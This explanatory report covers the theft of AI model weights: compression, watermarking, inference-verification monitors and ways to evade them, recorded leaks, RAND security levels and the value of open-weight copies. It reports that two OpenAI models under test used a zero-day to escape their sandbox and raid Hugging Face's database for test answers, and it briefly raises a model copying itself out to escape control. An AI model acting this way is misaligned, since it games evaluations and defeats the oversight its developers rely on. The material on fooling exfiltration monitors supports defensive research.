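Brown and colleagues tried three changes to the weights as defences. One was further training to make the weights harder to compress, but it made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, which is a small obstacle to someone who can shrink the file by a factor of 14.

The owner can also keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the answers, so pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can partly undo this by converting every piece to a standard form. The researchers got a single converted layer working again with a few dozen steps of training, but restoring a whole model looked much harder.

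They were most hopeful about **forensic watermarks**, small changes to the weights that record when and where the owner made each copy. Adding a watermark takes a tenth of a second per layer, and the mark was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, because the repair training used as many as a billion tokens, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it can help the owner prove one and find where security failed.

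### Checking answers by recomputing them

A thief who controls the server that writes a model's answers can disguise stolen data as ordinary answers, which traffic limits alone can't detect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing a random sample of the answers on a separate, trusted machine.

This is possible because the random draws that choose each token come from a starting number called the seed. With the same weights, question and seed, the trusted machine should choose the same tokens. Small rounding differences could change about 2% of tokens even without tampering, so a thief who wants to avoid detection has to keep any changes within that 2%.

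Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the trusted machine can process all the tokens together, as in training. This typically uses the chips three to five times more efficiently. The machine also needs to check only a small part of the traffic. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would find about 1,000 of the messages carrying stolen data each day.

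On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of four models tested, the method cut the information a thief could send without detection to under 0.5% of the traffic, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. This is a cautious estimate, because it assumes the thief makes perfect use of every choice the checker would accept. The paper is inconsistent about how many legitimate tokens the method wrongly flags, giving the limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.01% in another. For 500-token answers, the first limit would allow about five false flags per answer, and the second about one in every 20 answers.

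Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out "1000Gb" a day, where the check raises the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200. These figures work only if "Gb" means gigabytes, because 1000 gigabits is only 125 GB, and at that daily rate the theft would take eight days even without the check.

With the same slowdown, taking V3 out through all of DeepSeek's servers would take nearly six months instead of 21 hours. A thief who first compressed the file to 96 GB would need only about 25 days. Owners should therefore base their limits on the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief, which may be much smaller than the one they store.

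### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm, but a checker that raises an alarm at every odd token will eventually accuse an honest server. Rinberg and colleagues let each provider decide how to combine the evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method for combining it.

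Their monitor looks for tokens that differ from the recomputed ones even though the choice wasn't close. Rounding rarely causes such differences. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each answer. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain such a token. The factor could then be 5.5 for an answer with one and 0.5 for an answer without one. On honest traffic the factors average 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. Four answers in a row with such a token would raise the score from 1 to about 915, above the alarm level of 200.

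A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for mistakes in measuring how honest servers behave, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a close choice.

They tested it on four open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights, using 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each setting. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every theft, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. They also turned Rinberg and colleagues' rule into an alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous. This alarm missed all of these thefts and went off in nearly every honest sequence. The later researchers chose to use the rule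 this way, so the result shows the need for a sound way to combine evidence more than it discredits the earlier limit on leaks.

A thief who knows the seed can imitate ordinary rounding errors much better. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor still detected every sequence that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected none, even at 0.030 bits. Normal runs of that model already produced many more mismatches, which made the thief's harder to detect.

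At 0.03 bits per token, all of DeepSeek's February traffic would carry about 0.6 GB a day. V3 would take nearly three years to leak at that rate, or about five months if the file were only 96 GB. The test stopped at 250 answers, so it doesn't show whether a leak could go unnoticed for that long. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent such small leaks.

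### Thefts that avoid the monitored connection

These tests all concern a thief who has taken over a server and can get data out only through its connection to customers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't tamper with the checking machine or its records and can't predict which answers it will check. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also need a period when the owner knows the server hasn't been taken over, and new measurements whenever the software, hardware or kind of question changes.

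None of this protects against someone who walks out with a disk. At one gigabyte per second, an insider could copy V3 to a portable drive in about 11 minutes without sending anything through the monitored connection. There may also be copies in backups or on developers' machines, where recomputing customers' answers would not detect a theft.

Anthropic addresses part of this risk by requiring a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, and permission expires automatically. But the company's 2025 security standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or attackers working for a state.

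In an October 2026 update to its safety plans, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether answers to real users came from a specific set of weights. It also plans to move some inference into isolated systems soon, and has tested running its work in environments cut off from outside networks. Those tests mainly measured how much the isolation would slow staff down and did not focus on the physical security that would need to accompany it. The company has since added the physical security of its data centres to a list of improvements it aims to mostly complete by July 2027.

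## Recorded leaks, thefts and security assessments

In two publicly known leaks of model weights, someone with permission to hold the files passed them on, and in another an intruder found them in a company's code storage. None of the publicly known leaks involved the slow, disguised transfers that bandwidth limits guard against.

### Weights that got out

NovelAI, a US company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, had its image model stolen in October 2022, days after launching it. An intruder got into the company's accounts on GitHub, a site for storing code, and the weights and source code were soon circulating on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The model was adapted from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, so it ran on an ordinary gaming computer with software that was already free. NovelAI confirmed the intrusion but could not recall the copies.

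Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 without a break-in. Meta announced it that February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four sizes of the model, about 235 gigabytes in total, on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but BitTorrent users download from each other, so there was no central server to shut down. The licence still allowed only research, which mattered to companies but not to anonymous users. That July, Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

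In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Within days, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was a quantised, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had made by further training Llama 2. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

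RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu. Miqu is the weaker example because its developer, Mistral, called the model old. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so better security on its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

### The Google engineer who took know-how

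Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers, took documents rather than model weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, GPU systems, networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

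As plain text, 2,000 pages are about six megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3's weight file. A bandwidth limit strict enough to block a transfer that small would also block most office work. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding also pasted the material into a notes app on his company laptop and uploaded it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

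While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming technology chief of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that refers to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August a judge overturned the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, during the months covered by the charges, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme after those months, in late 2023.

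On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned entities at five. Prosecutors could bring Ding to court because he lived in the United States. They would have had far less power over an intruder working from abroad, and punishing a thief does not take back what a rival has already learned.

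### Stolen access and stolen data

In April 2026, outsiders used a leading closed model without obtaining its weights. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, to only a limited number of companies, but members of a private chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web adds that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses.

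SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of its access. The group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread further. Providers can cut off this kind of access once they detect it.

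According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, two AI models broke into Hugging Face's production database in July to look for the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, in an isolated environment. They found a **zero-day**, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, and used it to reach the internet.

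*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed its models' role days later. Hugging Face warned that the intruders had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but did not mention stolen weights. The exposed credentials were still a risk, because developers can keep private models on the site and a stolen login may give access to them.

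Earlier intruders took other kinds of information. In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email.

### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

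As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. (A frontier model matches or exceeds the best models of its time.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights up to December 2025. That finding is correct for frontier models but not for all models, because the theft of NovelAI's weights was publicly confirmed.

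A theft could easily stay secret. The owner may never notice it, or may notice and prefer to keep quiet. A state that stole a model for military or intelligence work would have good reason to use it privately. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intruders also go undetected for years.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that someone has stolen a frontier model at 30%, and expects one in five such thefts to have become public by now. The lack of reports should lower the estimate only to about 26%. It is much stronger evidence that nobody has posted a frontier model's weights online, because thousands of people would have noticed, as they did with LLaMA.

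### How RAND assessed the threat

RAND relied mostly on experts for its 2024 report because there were few public cases to study. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. From these interviews and published sources, it compiled a list of 38 ways to steal weights. RAND included a method if there was evidence that it had worked against a real computer system, if most experts who commented expected it to become practical, or if several experts said attackers had used it in secret.

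Attack methods range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others depend on small oversights. In one case outside AI, the attack on the password manager LastPass began with a media program on an employee's home computer. The employee had not installed a security update released more than two years earlier.

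RAND divided attackers into five classes and, with the experts' help, scored how feasible each method was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. It assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. The scores are rough summaries of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about what states can do, especially with spying equipment and large stocks of zero-days. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes.

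RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login and a record of who used what |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
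| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

At SL3, engineers can work with a model but cannot freely copy its weight file. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and staff and software monitor for unusual behaviour. Guards search the building for unauthorised devices, and decoy files or machines help expose intruders. The company hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, gives the team its designs and code, and has it test what a dishonest employee could do. The company also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners.

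At SL5, nobody enters the room with the weights unsupervised, and even people with approved access can't take large amounts of data out. The company either makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. It also needs eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, two layers would let through a quarter of all attacks and eight would let through 0.4%. Real layers are seldom fully independent, however, and an attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on another machine could bypass all of them.

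RAND's feasibility scores date from 2024, and some are probably too low now. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) said that leading AI agents can find zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) on their own. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example. Finding zero-days used to require skilled specialists, so better AI models may let weaker attackers use them. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

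### Protecting ideas as well as files

RAND extended its framework to know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). They list 44 ways to steal training methods and define five levels of protection. Training methods are harder to contain than a weight file because an employee can accidentally reveal one in a conference talk. The experts they consulted rated attacks that exploit people and poor procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

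The report estimates that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind the leader could cut the computation it needs to an eighth by stealing and understanding all of the leader's methods. This is an upper estimate, because some of the methods would probably have been published or rediscovered anyway.

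The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information they need for their work. The first two security levels consist of good security habits that most companies could adopt with little disruption. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, separate network zones and a programme for detecting disloyal staff. The highest levels can involve shielded buildings, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

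A company may protect its weights and its methods to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods, because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. That choice would leave its methods exposed to insiders like Ding, since protection against insiders begins at level 3.

### What developers promise

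According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers say they will protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic's 2025 security standard falls somewhat short of SL3 because it leaves out sophisticated insiders.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended protection similar to RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for models that could significantly help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations depend on what a model can do, so they don't show what protection Google's current models have.

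According to RAND, no company could meet SL5 in 2024, and it remains a goal. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The group published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft thanks security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions, but says they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their help with the draft is weaker evidence that the companies intend to reach SL5 than a company's promise to build an SL5 system by a certain date.

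Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that securing frontier AI does not require starting from scratch, and recommended established practices such as access controls, monitoring and test attacks. This is sound advice for the lower security levels, and RAND recommends much the same for them. But Meserole discussed unauthorised distillation at length and did not address the theft of weights, so his testimony leaves open whether standard practices would stop a determined state from stealing them.

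### Whether the strongest states can be kept out

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how well model weights can be protected. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others called such a limit unnecessary or impractical. They were equally divided over limits on outgoing data, which supporters considered very effective and little trouble to work under. Critics expected these limits to fail while badly disrupting legitimate work.

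The SL5 Task Force designs its defences for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes an **air-gapped** network, which has no connection to any outside network. The weights stay in even more isolated areas within this network, where computers run only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. If a transfer out of these areas exceeds the data limit, staff have to carry the data on encrypted drives.

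This could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might still work if staff carried updates between sites once a day, but they call this speculative. They also doubt that today's hardware is ready, because the security of commercial AI chips generally isn't designed to withstand physical attacks. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

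A system that sells answers to millions of customers can't be cut off from the internet. In 2024, RAND judged it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products to protect any connected system from a capable and determined state. The Task Force avoids part of this problem by concentrating on models that developers use internally, above all to automate AI research. It expects this work to become more valuable than sales to customers. If that happens, developers will lose less revenue by isolating these models, but they will still have to accept weaker protection for the models they sell.

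The Cipher Brief's article also identifies unreleased models as the most important targets and argues that companies can't protect them alone. It calls for intelligence agencies to warn developers of planned attacks and for a single federal agency to coordinate support. Even government help has limits. RAND points out that a company is much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are trying to steal from it.

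Experts increasingly treat securing model weights as a research problem as well as a management one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes hardware that would protect the weights directly. RAND's experts had overwhelmingly supported a related technology, **confidential computing**, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. It could reduce the conflict between security and productivity because engineers could use a model without exposing its weights to the rest of the computer.

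No similar technology can protect ideas that researchers need to discuss. If teams are strictly barred from sharing their work, one team can't learn that another has already solved the problem it is working on, or spot mistakes in the other team's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect high security for know-how to disrupt daily work more than high security for weights, but they don't estimate how much it would slow research.

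Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of its rivals, a complete theft of its methods would erase that lead, and strict secrecy would slow its research by a quarter. Secrecy would then set the company back three months a year, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the annual chance of such a theft by at least 25 percentage points. The threshold would be higher if rivals needed a long time to use the stolen methods, and lower if those methods could help someone build a weapon.

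## What holders of open weights can do with them

The best evidence of what a stolen copy of a leading closed model would be worth comes from open-weight models, because nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. Much like a thief, someone who downloads an open-weight model has the file but not the developer's staff, chips or training data. The most useful example is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size and was the strongest open-weight model when Moonshot published it on 4 November.

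### The hardware for one copy

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the file at 1,561 gigabytes (GB). At four bits per weight, the file would be 1,400 GB, so some parts of the model must use more than four bits.

The whole file has to fit in the chips' fast memory, with room left for the KV caches of current conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running language models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, which have about 288 GB of memory each. Eight of Nvidia's older B200s have 1,536 GB in total, slightly less than the size of the file, so K3 needs 16 of them.

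Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, a reduced price for spare capacity that the cloud company can take back at short notice. A full year at that rate would cost about $560,000. Buying the chips costs more upfront. A user in the Hugging Face discussion *System requirements?* estimated that K3 needs 35 Nvidia H100 chips costing $875,000 to $1.4 million. That estimate allows one byte per weight, nearly twice what the published file uses. At the same prices, 24 H100s would hold the file with some memory to spare and cost $600,000 to $960,000, excluding servers, networking and electricity. These prices are unofficial, but they suggest that a university department or a medium-sized company could afford to run a copy.

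Running K3 for a single user is fast but expensive. In vLLM's test, K3 generated 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that speed, a deployment that rents for $64 an hour would cost about $150 per million tokens, ten times what Moonshot charges. About ten people would have to use it continuously, each at that speed, to bring the cost down to Moonshot's price. This comparison is rough because the speed and the rental price may come from different hardware.

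Serving the public requires far more chips. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek handled enough traffic to give 34 million people ten 500-token answers each. K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's models, so the same traffic would occupy about 5,100 chips of the type DeepSeek used and cost about $89 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 160 times the cost of running one copy for a year, though newer chips would reduce it. According to Spheron, another company that rents out chips, Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips.

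### What independent hosts charge

Several companies that had no part in training K3 sell access to it, including Together AI, Nebius and Novita. All three charge the same as Moonshot, according to CloudPrice, a site that compares cloud prices. Another host also charges that price, according to SiliconFlow's *Kimi-K3*. Moonshot cut its price by a third for K3.1 Pro, to what Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes as half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) is the source for the prices of the newest closed models.

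| Model | Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | Moonshot | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Four independent hosts | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Moonshot | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | OpenAI | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |

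The hosts didn't pay to train K3, yet they don't charge less for it than Moonshot, which did. The licence may be part of the reason. According to Lambda, a cloud company, it has a clause on selling the model as a service. For K3.1 Pro, a host with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Someone who stole a model's weights would ignore the licence but would still need chips to run the model. Moonshot's later price cut also suggests that a model's owner has room to lower its price in response to cheaper rivals.

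### Adapting a model

Holders can also train the model further for their own purposes, and the 6ND rule can be used to estimate the cost. Training K3 on 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in all, would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training, that would take 4,200 GPU-hours and cost about $8,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. If Moonshot pre-trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, the pre-training would have cost about $15.5 million at the same rate, or more than 1,800 times as much.

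The short run still needs a large cluster. Ordinary training keeps a more precise copy of every weight, its slope and two running averages, which typically take about 16 bytes per weight. For K3, that is 45,000 GB, enough to fill the memory of 560 H100s. Those chips would finish the 8 billion tokens in under eight hours, so the difficulty is obtaining them and keeping them working together. Holders can avoid most of this difficulty by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of new ones, though that limits how much the model can change.

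Larger improvements take more computation and time. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by using much more computation in the later stages of K3's training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. Moonshot needed three months between the two releases, even though it already had the data, the training code and the people who had built K3.

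People outside Moonshot have made K3 faster. Inferact trained a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to check together, which raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. An independent programmer improved part of the code that Moonshot published for K3's attention layers, and vLLM adopted the changes within days. Someone who had stolen a model's weights couldn't ask strangers for this kind of help without revealing that they had them.

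Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards built into them, as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, points out.

### How long a copy stays ahead

A stolen model loses its exclusive value once anyone can download an equally good one. Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones therefore indicate how long a stolen model would keep that value.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted a closed model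 as clearly better if the open one beat it in fewer than 5% of the samples.

That rule is generous to open models. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below GPT-5.2 from December (153.7). The two-point gap between K2.6 and GPT-5.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, so the rule could treat them as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

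Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by a factor of almost two. But it warns that testers often run open models through outside hosts, and faulty hosting can make the models look worse than they are.

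*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

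AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One attack, on a network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has fewer such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

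The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show what either model could do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, which probably lowered their scores slightly. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, but it warns that the lag may not keep narrowing, because two closed models made unusually large gains in April 2026.

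Later results leave that question open. AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

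The most recent general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's score 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. On this index, a thief who had taken Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of everyone with a free download for about two months. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, the lead would have lasted at most five months.

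The lag could grow if open models depend on closed ones, because better defences against unauthorised distillation might then slow open developers down. Several of the leading open developers have been accused of it. The lag would also grow if those developers stopped publishing their best weights. For now, the estimates suggest that a stolen copy of a public model would be ahead of open models for about two to seven months, or a little longer if private benchmarks are the better guide. After that, the copy would give no advantage over a free download, and defenders would have had time to prepare for what it can do.

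### What the file leaves out

Even developers who publish their weights withhold much of the information about how they made them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

The weights reveal the model's design, such as the number of layers and experts. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a thief would learn little else about how to do AI research unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents. In that case, the thief might get it to repeat the methods described in them. A reader of the post doubted that current models contain such material. Banerjee also thinks anyone able to steal the weights would probably have stolen many of the methods too.

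A thief without the developer's methods and staff has to wait for the next version like everyone else, or steal again. Banerjee suggests that a developer would tighten its security after a first theft, so an attacker may have only one chance and should want to use it on the most valuable model.

### Who would gain from a theft

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access. He argues that a country such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and that a large provider spreads its costs over far more customers. The prices for K3 partly support him, since even hosts that get the weights for free and operate legally don't undercut Moonshot.

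Selling access to a stolen model could still be profitable. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as K3.1 Pro, which has a similar score. If Fable 5.1 costs about as much to run as K3.1 Pro, someone with enough chips could sell access to a stolen copy for much less than Anthropic charged. But Anthropic could cut its price too, and customers would have to trust an illegal seller with their data. Banerjee adds that a developer could train a model to respond to a secret phrase and use the phrase to identify a stolen copy.

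A holder of the weights could sell them to another government without needing chips to run the model. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more but isn't sure anyone would pay it, because a free model may be only a few months behind. Other motives he lists include publishing the weights on principle and using a model without its safeguards for surveillance or weapons development. He also considers whether a model might copy itself out to escape its developer's control.

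A state has a much stronger reason to steal a model if the model is unreleased and the state plans to use it privately. No open model would match it yet, and the owner couldn't respond by cutting prices because the state wouldn't be selling anything. Stealing the model three months before its planned release would also extend the state's lead over open models by three months.

Banerjee sees the most value in a model that speeds up AI research. In his example, a stolen model makes research five times as fast, so four months of private use would produce 20 months of progress. The fivefold speedup is hypothetical, and it would require enough chips to run both the model and the extra experiments. Developers spend most of their computing budget on research, so a state with few chips would get a much smaller speedup.

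Chips matter less for espionage or hacking, where a modest number of copies could be useful. At $64 an hour each, 100 deployments of a model like K3 would cost $56 million a year, which many governments could pay. Banerjee wrote his list in about an hour and supports it with argument rather than data. The cost of running open models still fits his main distinction, since a thief would struggle to compete with the owner for customers but a state could easily afford to use the model itself.

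### Where the comparison with theft fails

Open models are easier to run than a stolen file would be. Moonshot and vLLM's developers worked on the software for running K3 in advance, so it was ready the day the weights were released. K3 needed that preparation because its design is unusual. In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size summary replaces the growing KV cache, so vLLM's developers had to redesign how vLLM stores and reuses earlier text. K3 also comes with a program that converts each request into the exact format the model requires. NVIDIA publishes tested settings for running K3 on 16 to 48 chips.

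A thief without the developer's code would have to work out such details alone, and the model might rely on chips that the thief couldn't buy. A state could probably overcome these problems, but the delay would use up part of a lead that may last only a few months.

A stolen copy could be more valuable than open models suggest, because developers can weaken a model before they publish it. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre. The published version solved 81% of the problems in a hard test of hacking skills, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without that restriction, which a thief inside the company could have taken.
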